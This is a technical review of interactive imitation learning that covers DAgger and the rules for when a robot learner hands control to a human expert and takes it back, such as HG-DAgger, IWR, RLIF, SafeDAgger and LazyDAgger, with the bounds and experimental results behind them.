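# When interactive imitation learners should hand control back to the demonstrator

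## Imitation learning with an expert on hand, and what a handover rule decides

Imitation learning trains a machine from examples of someone doing a task. For example, a person steers a car or guides a robot arm while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions at each moment. A learning algorithm then fits a policy to the recording. The policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the machine observes to its next action. The policy in training is called the learner, and the person it copies is the expert, though a planning program or a stronger model can also fill that role. In interactive imitation learning, the expert stays on hand after the first recording and can correct the learner, or take control from it, while it works.

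Someone or something then has to decide who acts when. A takeover is the moment control passes from the learner to the expert, a return is the moment it passes back, and the gate is the rule that triggers both. Most research on gates comes from robotics, but the same decision now comes up with language-model agents. These models work through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and partway through they have to either carry on or stop and ask a person.

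### Behaviour cloning and the drift away from the demonstrations

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, needs no expert once the demonstrations are recorded. It treats each recorded pair of state and action as a supervised training example. If the actions are continuous, such as steering angles, training reduces the squared distance between the policy's output and the expert's action. If they are discrete, such as button presses, training raises the probability the policy assigns to the expert's choice. The policy never copies the expert exactly. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists some of the reasons: the network may be too small, the recording covers only some situations, sensors are noisy, and human demonstrators overshoot and hesitate.

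Small errors can grow because each action helps determine what the machine sees next. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is more likely to be wrong as well. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, met this problem when they taught a small drone to fly through a forest. Human pilots avoid trees early, so their recordings consist mostly of straight flight with trees off to the side. The cloned controller sometimes headed straight for a tree and got closer than any pilot had, and the recordings contained no example of the hard turn it needed.

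Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the price of this drift can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, so that J, the expected total cost of a policy, lies between 0 and T. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

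J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The chance that the learner makes any mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may be in a state that no demonstration covers, so the bound has to allow for the worst cost at each of up to T remaining steps. On some tasks the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so a better proof would not remove the square in general.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which trains the learner on the states that the learner itself reaches. Their analysis rests on a different bound:

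J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

Here ε is the learner's error rate on its own states, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every action from the next step onwards. The proof compares two runs, one in which the expert takes over one step later than in the other. The learner's extra step adds at most u, and only if the learner and the expert disagree there. Summed over all T steps, the added cost is at most uTε.

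With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected number of slips is about 0.1 under either bound, but the bounds differ in how much task loss they allow per slip. The cloning bound allows up to 100, which gives an extra loss of 10. The other bound allows u, which gives 0.1u. If the expert could recover from any mistake within a step or two, u is around 1 or 2 and the extra loss is 0.1 or 0.2. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u is 100 and both bounds give 10.

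The comparison slightly favours DAgger, because the two ε's need not be equal. States that follow a mistake often require harder manoeuvres than any in a clean demonstration. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example in which a simulated point robot became four times heavier if it entered a certain region. The expert never went there, and a cloned linear policy matched the expert. DAgger's learner did go there, tried to fit one linear rule to both regions, and failed to converge. DAgger's guarantee also adds a constant to the bound, needs a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT, and assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

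### The DAgger loop

The algorithm itself is short.

1. The expert performs the task, and behaviour cloning on the recording produces a first policy.
2. That policy runs the task while the machine records every state it reaches.
3. The expert supplies, for each of those states, the action that he or she would have taken. These answers are the labels.
4. The algorithm adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a fresh policy on the whole collection.
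5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, after which the algorithm returns whichever policy did best on validation data.

An early policy may be so poor that it spends its runs in places a competent policy would never visit. DAgger therefore has an optional mixing parameter, β, between 0 and 1. At each step, the machine executes the expert's action with probability β and the learner's otherwise. Santana points out that it always executes one action or the other, even though the formula looks like a weighted average of the two. The expert's action goes into the dataset either way. β usually starts at 1, which makes the first round a plain demonstration. It can then drop straight to 0 or shrink by a constant factor each round; the theory only requires that its average over the rounds tend to zero.

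Ross and colleagues tried the loop on two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, a human expert supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, about 1,000 data points. Adding expert laps did not make the cloned policy fall off less often, because the laps were all much alike and none contained a recovery. The DAgger policy had stopped falling off by the fifteenth round. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned Mario stayed stuck once it was pressed against one. DAgger's learner also got stuck, but the expert labeled those states, and the learner learned to get out. Halving β each round did slightly better than dropping it to zero after the first (an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980), perhaps because the planner's occasional moves freed Mario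 and led to more varied data.

DAgger also collects more labels than a single batch of demonstrations, so part of its advantage might come from quantity alone. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of quantity from that of covering the states the learner visits. Cloning on 26,373 labels succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes. Cloning on 111,555 labels, all from runs under the teacher's control, reached 78.8%, and DAgger with as many labels reached 90.7%. The paper credits most of DAgger's advantage to its coverage of learner-visited states. By these figures, about half of the total 24-point gain comes from having more labels and half from that coverage, though the first DAgger round had already reached 87.1% with only 57,125 labels.

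The importance of placement also depends on the policy. In 100 random grid worlds with a simulated expert, Laskey and colleagues found a clear advantage for DAgger when the policy was a linear classifier and none when it was a deep decision tree that could represent the expert exactly. Similarly, the experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that cloning errors grow with the horizon mainly when the policy class cannot express what the expert does. Later theory removes cloning's penalty for long tasks in some discrete settings but makes it exponential in continuous control, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recounts.

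### Why people make poor labellers

The planning program in the Mario experiment could label any state instantly and correctly. People find this much harder, as the drone experiments showed. While the learner flew, the pilot moved a joystick to show what the drone should be doing, but the joystick had no effect on the drone. Pilots could easily choose left or right, but without seeing the drone respond they struggled to judge how far to turn. They tended to turn too much, and the learner copied this. They also reacted late, because they had to respond to whatever the drone did next instead of following a manoeuvre they had planned themselves. Ross and colleagues added a line on the camera image to show roughly where the current command would lead, and let pilots label a recording at a third of the real speed. For safety, they also let the pilot take control or force a landing before a crash,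 so their version of DAgger already included a rough takeover rule.

Laskey and colleagues compared demonstrations with after-the-fact labelling by having ten students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. In one condition, the students gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. In the other, they gave 20 that way and then labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts with a mouse, on half-speed video. The resulting policies succeeded about 60% and 40% of the time respectively. The gap alone does not show that the labels were poor, since recoveries may simply be harder to learn. In a follow-up, five of the participants drove the robot and then tried to reproduce their own commands through the labelling interface. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for forward and backward movement. This was a pilot study on one task, so the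 exact figures deserve little weight, but people who cannot reproduce their own commands are unlikely to label a robot's mistakes more accurately.

Setting β above zero gives the expert some real control, but only at random moments. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that a driver experiences this as lag in the controls. People are sensitive to small delays and adapt to them, so the labels drift away from how the expert would normally drive. A related problem in aviation is pilot-induced oscillation, where a pilot's corrections overshoot and call for further corrections. Switching between two stable controllers in the wrong pattern can also make the system unstable. A larger β reduces these problems, but at β = 1 DAgger becomes behaviour cloning, and Kelly and colleagues doubt that every task has a satisfactory value in between. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) still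 gives oscillation under constant switching as a reason experts struggle to provide corrections.

### The three decisions in a handover rule

Most later work avoids this problem by giving the expert full control for an unbroken stretch. A rule with some reason for each switch then has to replace the coin toss. Such a rule involves three decisions: when the expert takes over, when the learner gets control back, and what the learner should learn from the episode.

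Takeover and return need different tests because different information is available for each. While the learner is in control, the expert's preferred action may be unknown, so a machine has to estimate it to detect trouble. During a takeover, the machine can compare the expert's actions with what the learner would have done in the same state. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference in information. Returning control also requires a forecast of how the learner will behave once it is alone again, which is difficult for a human expert, who cannot directly see what the policy has learned.

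DAgger trains the learner on every state it encountered, each labeled by the expert. A system built on takeovers usually has labels only for the stretches in which the expert acted. It can train on those alone, or also keep the learner's own actions and weight the two kinds of data differently. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) treat the weighting of samples as a separate choice from who triggers a takeover and when. Takeovers provide better labels, but *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* notes that a long stretch of expert control may carry the machine far from the states its own policy would reach, which are the states DAgger was designed to cover.

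Rules also differ in who operates the gate. Under an expert-gated rule, the expert watches and decides when to step in. Robotics papers call this human-gated, and HG-DAgger is the standard example. *DeMaVLA* (2026) uses this approach with a model that folds clothes from camera images and instructions. Its operators take full control whenever a fold goes wrong, steer the robot back to a valid state, and feed the correction into further training. The share of time they spend intervening also helps measure whether collecting more data is worthwhile. But an expert-gated rule needs someone who watches constantly and can recognise trouble in time to act.

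Under a learner-gated rule (called robot-gated in the robotics papers), the learner decides when to request a takeover. The expert can do other things in the meantime, so one person can supervise several machines. The weak point becomes the learner's ability to detect that it is in trouble, because it makes no request when that detection fails. The two kinds of gate can be combined, so that the expert can also step in without a request.

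### Supervisor burden

To compare gates one needs a measure of what they cost the expert. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define supervisor burden as

B = C(L + I).

C is the expected number of takeovers in an episode. L is the total delay from switching to the expert and back, measured in units of one action. It covers the time the expert needs to drop other work, reach the controls and understand the situation. I is the expected number of actions the expert performs per takeover.

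Suppose L is 30. Ten takeovers of two actions each take 10 × (30 + 2) = 320 time units. Two takeovers of ten actions each also use 20 expert actions, but take only 2 × (30 + 10) = 80. Without the switching delay, both would take 20. When switching is slow, a few long takeovers therefore take much less time than many short ones, which makes the coin toss in DAgger look even worse. The example is adapted from LazyDAgger, whose formula counts each switch separately, so its L is half as large for the same delay.

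A learner that never asked for help would have a burden of zero, so minimizing B cannot be the only goal. Hoque and colleagues instead aim to get the learner as close as possible to the expert while keeping B under a limit. The formula also leaves out time spent watching, so an expert who watches a robot for an hour without touching the controls adds nothing to B. Comparisons of B between expert-gated and learner-gated rules therefore understate the burden of the expert-gated ones.

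### Label, control, information and permission

So far we have assumed that the expert contributes an action. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, divides human feedback into corrective feedback, which shows the learner how to act better, and evaluative feedback, which only grades what it did. A finer division is useful for language-model agents, because people often help them without doing any of their work.

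Imagine that an engineer asks a coding agent to move customer records into a new database, and the agent finds two settings files that name different destinations. The engineer could supply any of four things:

- A label is the command the engineer would have typed at that point, noted down for later training. It does nothing for the run in progress.
- Control means the engineer takes the keyboard and carries out the step, or the rest of the job.
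- Information is a fact the agent lacks, for instance that the second file is out of date. The agent then goes on by itself.
- Permission is a yes or no to something the agent already proposes to do, such as overwriting the old records.

The conflict between the two files is a blocker, meaning a gap or contradiction in the task that the agent cannot resolve without asking. More demonstrations would not remove it. Kelly and colleagues' notation allows for this problem, because the expert sees the full state and the learner sees only an observation of it. If the right action depends on something outside the observation, two identical observations can carry different labels, and no policy can fit both. A takeover in such a case completes the task but teaches the agent very little about what to do next time. A one-line answer would have taken the engineer less effort, although L may be hardly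 any smaller, since the engineer still has to stop other work and understand the question.

Permission carries even less training signal, because a refusal rules out one action but doesn't show which action would be better. It is useful because it comes before the action. In the bound for DAgger, u is the damage that remains even if the expert takes over immediately after a mistake. That damage is close to zero for a misplaced file, but for lost customer records with no backup it may be all the damage the task can incur, and even a skilled engineer can't reduce it afterwards.

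## Robot experiments in which the expert decides when to take over

In HG-DAgger, the learner drives until the expert thinks it has entered an unsafe state. The expert then steers back to safety and returns control whenever he or she chooses. Kelly and colleagues write the gate as g(x), which is 1 when the expert considers state x unsafe and 0 otherwise. The machine executes

g(x) · expert(x) + (1 − g(x)) · learner(o),

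where o is the learner's observation of x. Nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance. The training set consists of the original demonstrations plus the expert's actions during takeovers, and HG-DAgger throws the learner's own actions away.

### HG-DAgger on the road

The learner in HG-DAgger is an ensemble of neural networks trained for the same task. Their outputs tend to be similar in states that the data cover well and to differ elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues measure this difference with a single number called doubt, which they calculate by taking the variance of each output across the networks and computing the length of the resulting vector. The computer logs the doubt at every takeover. After training, they set a safety threshold, τ, to the average of the last quarter of the log, because those entries come from policies close to the finished one. In these experiments, they used the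 threshold to predict where the finished policy would drive badly, not to trigger takeovers. They suggested an automatic gate as future work.

The task was to weave between parked cars, spaced about 30 metres apart, on a two-lane, one-way road. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert labels, and received roughly 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily with HG-DAgger than with the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the expert's share of control shrank. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the expert's sense of lag had made the labels worse by then.

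They tested the threshold by starting the trained policy in similar states with doubt below or above τ. The car had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when started below τ, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 when started above it. Doubt therefore helps predict risk. But τ is an average of the doubt at expert takeovers, so some takeovers happened at lower doubt, and an automatic gate set at τ would not have handed over control at those moments.

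The test on a real car used simulated obstacles, with a safety driver on board. The cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, DAgger had one of each, and HG-DAgger had none. HG-DAgger's steering distribution was also 21% closer to the human drivers' than DAgger's was. However, the published rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each. A policy that averages two incidents per kilometre, as DAgger's did, would still complete about one kilometre in seven without an incident. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further tests.

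### What happened before the takeover

HG-DAgger learns from the expert's actions but does not use their timing. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how this can fail with a learner that comes to a fork where the left branch leads to trouble. Whenever the learner turns left, the expert takes over and demonstrates the recovery. The takeover data then contain only recoveries, so a policy that always turns left and recovers perfectly has no training error on them. This is a worst case, since the initial demonstrations would normally include some right turns.

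Their alternative, EIL for short, gives every action a in state s a cost, Q(s, a), and the policy picks the cheapest action. A fixed threshold B separates acceptable costs from bad ones. Each stretch of a run then adds its own term to the loss:

- While the expert leaves the learner alone, its actions count as good enough. The loss is max(0, Q − B), which penalises any cost above the threshold.
- The last steps before a takeover count as faults. The loss is max(0, B − Q), which penalises any cost below it.
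- During a takeover, the expert's action should be cheaper than every alternative a′. The loss is the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over the alternatives.

Without the first two terms, EIL reduces to HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues tested both on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres, and marked the 15 steps before each takeover as faults. The table shows how much data each method needed before the car stopped colliding on a sharp right turn, and how jerky its steering was at the end of training.

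| | Steps driven by the expert | All steps | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions with half as much driving, but it weaved because most of its data came from abrupt recoveries, which it imitated. EIL also learned from the smooth stretches in which the expert had not intervened. In simulation, EIL also needed less data than HG-DAgger, but the expert there was a program that applied a fixed, precise standard for what was good enough.

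### Giving takeovers more weight

A simpler way to use the learner's own actions is to imitate them too, but to count them less. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, call their version Intervention Weighted Regression, or IWR. They reasoned that people tend to step in at bottlenecks, such as fitting a pod into a coffee machine, where only a precise sequence of movements works. IWR fills half of every training batch with takeover steps (I) and half with all the others (R), and minimises

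‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²,

where π(s) is the learner's action and a is the recorded one. If takeovers make up a tenth of the data, each takeover step counts nine times as much as any other step. The second half of the batch keeps the new policy close to the old one, so the robot still tends to arrive at the places where the expert has shown it what to do.

The operators watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser and steered it by moving a smartphone. They began with 30 demonstrations and then added three rounds of takeovers. For comparison, they also recorded complete demonstrations with about as many human-controlled steps as the takeovers. One operator tested a task that involved threading a rod through a ring, where the starting policy succeeded in 58% of runs. Extra demonstrations raised this to 77%, HG-DAgger to 75% and IWR to 87%. On the coffee machine task, with three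 operators, the starting policy succeeded in 52% of runs, compared with 65% for extra demonstrations, 70% for HG-DAgger and 88% for IWR. These figures come from the best saved version of each policy, so they probably overstate performance a little.

Mandlekar and colleagues then swapped the datasets. IWR trained on the coffee data collected with HG-DAgger still reached 86%, while HG-DAgger trained on IWR's data reached only 72%. Most of the advantage therefore came from how IWR used the takeovers. Keeping all the data without rebalancing gave 75% on the threading task, no better than HG-DAgger. The same amount of human control taught the learner more through takeovers than through full demonstrations, which is good evidence that people choose useful moments to step in, at least when they watch a single robot. But IWR also trained on the learner's own runs, which the demonstration-only policy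 lacked, so timing may not explain the whole gain.

IWR still imitates the mistakes that led to each takeover. Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built for robots already at work, removes them. It sorts the data into demonstrations, takeovers, the 15 learner actions before each takeover, and all other learner actions. A sample from class c gets the weight

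w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of that class in the data and P\*(c) is the share it should have. Takeovers get half of the total, the actions just before them get nothing, demonstrations keep their natural share, and other learner actions get the rest. Suppose the four classes make up 10%, 10%, 5% and 75% of the data. Their weights are then 1, 5, 0 and about 0.53. IWR would give the same takeovers a weight of 5, but would count the demonstrations at only 0.56, because it groups them with the learner's actions.

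After three rounds, Sirius had improved success over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on a real arm, which inserted gears and packed coffee pods. The real-arm figure comes from one training run and 32 trials per method. Performance peaked when takeovers made up half of the weighted data, and it fell when Liu and colleagues stopped treating any one class of data specially. They also found that storing 500 runs was enough if the system discarded the runs with the fewest takeovers first. On one task, those 500 runs were 15% of the data, and the policy did as well as it did with all the data, or slightly better.

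### Takeovers as penalties

These methods all copy the expert's corrections, which makes sense only if the corrections are good. It is often easier to notice a mistake than to fix it well. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a crash, and a car that copied this would learn to brake hard rather than avoid such situations. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the takeover itself as the training signal. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0. A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest total reward, which is one that gives the expert the least reason to step in. The expert's actions also go into the data, but the learner doesn't have to copy them.

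Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of varying skill, scoring performance on a scale where 100 is strong. When the expert scored only about 15 at controlling a hopping robot, RLIF reached 108 and HG-DAgger 25. The gap was smaller with a better expert. When the expert scored about 90 at turning a pen with a robot hand, RLIF reached 88 and HG-DAgger 73.

However, the weak experts in these tests were weak only at acting. They decided when to intervene using a separate value function, which estimates how well things will go after a given action and could be much better than their own control skills. When Luo and colleagues made the value function less accurate, the learner got worse too. With randomly timed interventions, RLIF's average on the pen task dropped from 78 to 35. In their theory, RLIF's performance also depends on the expert's judgement. The bound on RLIF's shortfall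 from the best possible policy includes either the expert's own shortfall or that of the policy behind the expert's judgement, whichever is smaller. The matching bound for DAgger includes only the expert's own shortfall.

Good timing made less difference to plain imitation with HG-DAgger. When simulated experts took over because their action differed enough from the learner's, HG-DAgger scored 54 on average on the pen task, against 38 with random takeovers. It scored lower than with random takeovers on a walking robot (37 against 67) and about the same on a hopping one. The random experts intervened with 85% probability at each step, so they probably supplied more data, and the comparison doesn't isolate timing. With a real person intervening, RLIF learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres and succeeded every time. It unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials after seven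 rounds.

### Correcting large robot models

Expert-gated correction is now a common way to adapt vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *SOP* (2026) applied HG-DAgger to such a model on ten two-armed robots. People took over when a robot failed or seemed about to, and a central computer continuously retrained the shared model. After three hours, the model succeeded in 94% to 98% of trials at restocking shelves, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

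A separate test compared corrections with more demonstrations, starting from a model pretrained on half the usual data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice with corrections raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The three hours are clock time, and the smaller experiments used up to four robots, so the robots may have worked for as many as 12 hours in total, still far less than 80. Unlike the original HG-DAgger, SOP also trains on the robots' unassisted runs, which brings it closer to IWR.

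A small number of corrections can also improve performance substantially. In *FlowDAgger* (2026), ten episodes with takeovers raised success at packing a toolbox from 13% to 80% without changing the underlying model, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 63%. In *Recova* (2026), where a robot learned to draw mahjong tiles, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth.

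Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, combined takeovers with reinforcement learning at the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Their model trains on all the data, successful or not, with each action marked as better or worse than a threshold. A value function marks most actions, but the expert's corrections are always marked as good, which is the assumption RLIF was designed to avoid. The full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved failures, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues doubt that corrections alone would have been enough. They note that a takeover disrupts the run, that even skilled operators correct unevenly, and that corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes.

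### Watching, late reactions and differences between experts

Like the formula for supervisor burden, the measures used in these experiments mostly leave out the time spent watching. In the right-turn experiment, EIL's expert drove for 311 steps and watched for another 809. HG-DAgger required 28% fewer steps of expert driving than EIL, and half as much time with an expert present. Liu and colleagues measured workload by the share of steps under human control, a measure they call simplistic. In *ARMADA* (2025), the intervention rate fell by 8.8 percentage points over three rounds of evaluation under Sirius and by 23.3 points with a system that detects its own failures, though that system started from a higher rate. Neither figure measures how tiring the supervision was, and an expert watching several robots at once can't give each of them the same attention.

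People also react late. The operator in the Sirius experiments took about two seconds to respond to a mistake, so Liu and colleagues discard 15 actions. With the same delay, a driver travelling at 5 metres per second would cover 10 metres before acting, a third of the distance between the parked cars in Kelly and colleagues' test. Delay also makes it harder to tell which actions were mistakes. EIL labels some mistakes as approved behaviour if its window before a takeover is too short, and some good actions as mistakes if the window is too long. RLIF penalises only the last step before a takeover and relies on reinforcement learning to trace the problem to earlier actions. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) studies timing directly by training HG-DAgger with the same objective on reactive corrections, proactive corrections and a mixture of both.

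Differences between experts are harder to judge, because few of these experiments used more than one. Liu and colleagues had a single operator for each task, and Spencer and colleagues trained theirs to be as consistent as possible. IWR's results varied by about nine points around the average on the coffee machine task, which had three operators, and by about five on the threading task, which had one, but the tasks differed too. Simulated experts show the possible problems more clearly. When Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the expert stepped in, a strict expert used more of its time and kept the learner from seeing its own mistakes, while a lenient one taught the learner too little. In a racing game, an expert that scored similar-looking states very differently limited how well both EIL and HG-DAgger could perform. A distracted supervisor could cause the same kind of error, because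 EIL would record every mistake the supervisor missed as approved.

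## Robot experiments in which the robot predicts disagreement or detects unfamiliar states

Under a learner-gated rule, the robot has to detect trouble without knowing what the expert would do. Early rules of this kind either predict how far the robot's action would differ from the expert's or measure how unfamiliar the current state is.

### SafeDAgger: predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict when the learner would steer differently from the expert. Their method is called SafeDAgger. For a state x that the learner observes as o, the disagreement is

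d(x) = ‖learner(o) − expert(x)‖².

A state counts as unsafe if d(x) exceeds a threshold τ. The second network is a classifier that takes the learner's image features as input and outputs p, the probability that the state is safe. Its training loss is −log p for a safe state and −log(1 − p) for an unsafe one. During a run, the expert takes over whenever the classifier predicts "unsafe", and the learner regains control as soon as the prediction returns to "safe".

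Some of the classifier's training data come from a separate set of demonstrations the learner has not trained on, where its errors should be more typical of those it would make on new roads. Zhang and Cho expected the classifier's job to be easier than driving, since it might only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one. In their sample images, it seemed to respond to other cars and sharp curves. Each training round adds only the states that the classifier flagged, labeled with the expert's actions, and then retrains both networks.

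The SafeDAgger experiments used a racing simulator with seven training tracks and three test tracks. The expert was a program that knew the positions of the other cars. Steering ran from −1 to 1, and the threshold τ on the squared difference between the learner's and expert's steering was 0.0025, so a difference of more than 0.05 counted as unsafe. About a fifth of the initial examples exceeded this limit. The cloned policy drove poorly alone but perfectly with the gate, which gave the expert control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, SafeDAgger's learner drove perfectly without help. DAgger's learner improved more slowly, although both methods added the same number of training examples in each round. SafeDAgger added states flagged as unsafe, while DAgger added a random sample of the states it had visited, so the flagged states were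 more useful for training than typical ones.

These results are less informative about human supervisors because the expert was a program, which can take over without difficulty for a single step of a simulator running at 30 steps per second. Zhang and Cho reported the expert's share of the driving but not how often control changed hands. They did train one version to predict disagreement a second in advance, which would give a person some warning, and found a similar trend.

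### EnsembleDAgger: adding a test of familiarity

A fixed limit on disagreement is hard to choose, because the same deviation can be harmless on an open road and cause a crash next to a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a second test. Their learner is an ensemble of networks, like HG-DAgger's, with an average action ā and a variance σ², and a* is the expert's action. The learner acts only if

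‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where χ is the limit on variance. The reasoning behind the second test is that experts usually keep away from danger, so dangerous states rarely appear in their demonstrations. High variance can therefore serve as a warning of danger as well as of unfamiliarity.

The first test uses the expert's real action, not a prediction, so the expert has to supply an action at every step. Only the variance test can run without the expert. This arrangement makes training safer but doesn't free the expert to do anything else. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, notes that it also reduces the delay while a person decides whether to step in.

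Menda and colleagues compared the two tests on a simulated pendulum, whose state is just an angle and a speed. They set the limits so that each test let the learner act in an equally large part of the state space. The variance test let it act near the training data, while the disagreement test let it act in scattered patches, some of them dangerous, where its output happened to match the expert's. In 30 repetitions with fixed limits, the learner using the variance test never left the region from which the expert could recover. With the disagreement test, it sometimes left that region, and a stricter τ reduced these failures but slowed learning.

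The variance test also did better on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, where it produced a better learner for the same loss of performance during training. Using both tests always improved the performance of the expert and learner together, but it improved the learner alone only slightly, and only at some settings. Familiarity was the better guide in both experiments. However, Menda and colleagues expect it to work only where the expert keeps a margin of safety, and they acknowledge that some tasks have bottlenecks where even the expert must pass close to danger.

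### LazyDAgger: a stricter test for giving control back

A rule that uses the same threshold to give the expert control and to take it back can switch control back and forth very quickly. Suppose the predicted disagreement over four steps is 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. With a single threshold of 0.5, the expert takes over at the first and third steps and gives control back at the second and fourth, so each takeover lasts one action. If the robot instead regains control only when disagreement falls below 0.2, the expert takes over once and acts in all four steps.

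The second rule, which has two thresholds, uses twice as many expert actions, so whether it burdens the expert less depends on L, the delay for switching to the expert and back. If the expert can return control after the fourth step, the burden is 2 × (L + 1) with one threshold and L + 4 with two. The burdens are equal when L is 2, but when L is 30, they are 62 with one threshold and 34 with two.

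LazyDAgger adds this gap between thresholds to SafeDAgger, along with two other changes:

- The return test uses the real disagreement, which the machine can measure during a takeover. SafeDAgger keeps relying on its classifier, which may wrongly predict that the learner is ready and end the takeover too soon.
- During training, the machine adds random noise to the expert's actions before executing them, but records the actions the expert intended. The expert therefore visits more of the states around the trouble spot and shows how to recover from them.

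Hoque and colleagues first tested LazyDAgger on three simulated robots, with a trained policy as the expert. Compared with SafeDAgger, it reduced switches by 79% on HalfCheetah, 56% on a two-legged walker and 46% on the four-legged Ant, and its learners did at least as well. Removing the noise made the results worse on all three robots, and using the classifier to decide when to return control to the robot made them worse on two. LazyDAgger had a lower burden than SafeDAgger at any delay L on HalfCheetah, but only at delays above about 9 actions on the walker and 15 on Ant. SafeDAgger might therefore be the better choice when switching is almost instant.

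A real robot then had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners and fold it into a triangle. It used a policy cloned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn further during the test. A person helped by clicking and dragging on a camera image. The table gives totals over ten trials per method.

| | Successful trials | Switches in either direction | Expert actions | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
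| Behaviour cloning | 0 | – | – | 119 |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

SafeDAgger's takeovers lasted little more than one action on average, which was often too short to get the cloth through a difficult stage. LazyDAgger's lasted about four. This test used equal takeover and return thresholds and no added noise, so the improvement must have come from checking the real disagreement. The person also performed almost half of all actions under LazyDAgger, compared with about a quarter under SafeDAgger, so some of the extra successes came from more human work.

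LazyDAgger's two failures, and three of SafeDAgger's eight, happened because the classifier did not request help when the learner's action was far from the expert's, which a better return rule can't fix. Setting the thresholds also took a lot of work, because each new value meant repeating the experiment with the expert present. Hoque and colleagues list this as a problem for future research.

### TubeDAgger: a boundary computed in advance

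Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, tried to avoid both the classifier and most of the tuning. Before training starts, a program uses runs by the expert to compute a region for each time step t that should contain the expert's state with a chosen confidence. Together, these regions form a tube through the state space. The machine then measures how far the current state s is from the centre of the tube:

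D = ‖A_t(s − c_t)‖ / r_t.

Here c_t is the centre at time t, r_t is the radius, and the matrix A_t rescales the region into a ball. D is 0 at the centre and 1 at the wall. The expert takes over when D rises above an upper limit and returns control when D falls below a lower one. In a simple navigation example, the limits were 0.7 and 0.2. This rule avoids some unnecessary takeovers because the learner can choose different actions from the expert as long as it stays on a familiar path.

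On HalfCheetah, control switched an average of 84 times under TubeDAgger before the learner could do the task alone, compared with 536 under LazyDAgger and 109 under EnsembleDAgger. On Ant, the averages were 187, 242 and 220 respectively. The paper's appendix gives quite different counts for the same tasks (for example, 10 instead of 187 for TubeDAgger on Ant), but TubeDAgger has the fewest switches there too. TubeDAgger's finished learners scored lower on these robots, with 9,135 on HalfCheetah against 10,197 for LazyDAgger and 10,790 for EnsembleDAgger, and about 4% less than both on Ant. On two pendulum tasks, they did as well as the others or better.

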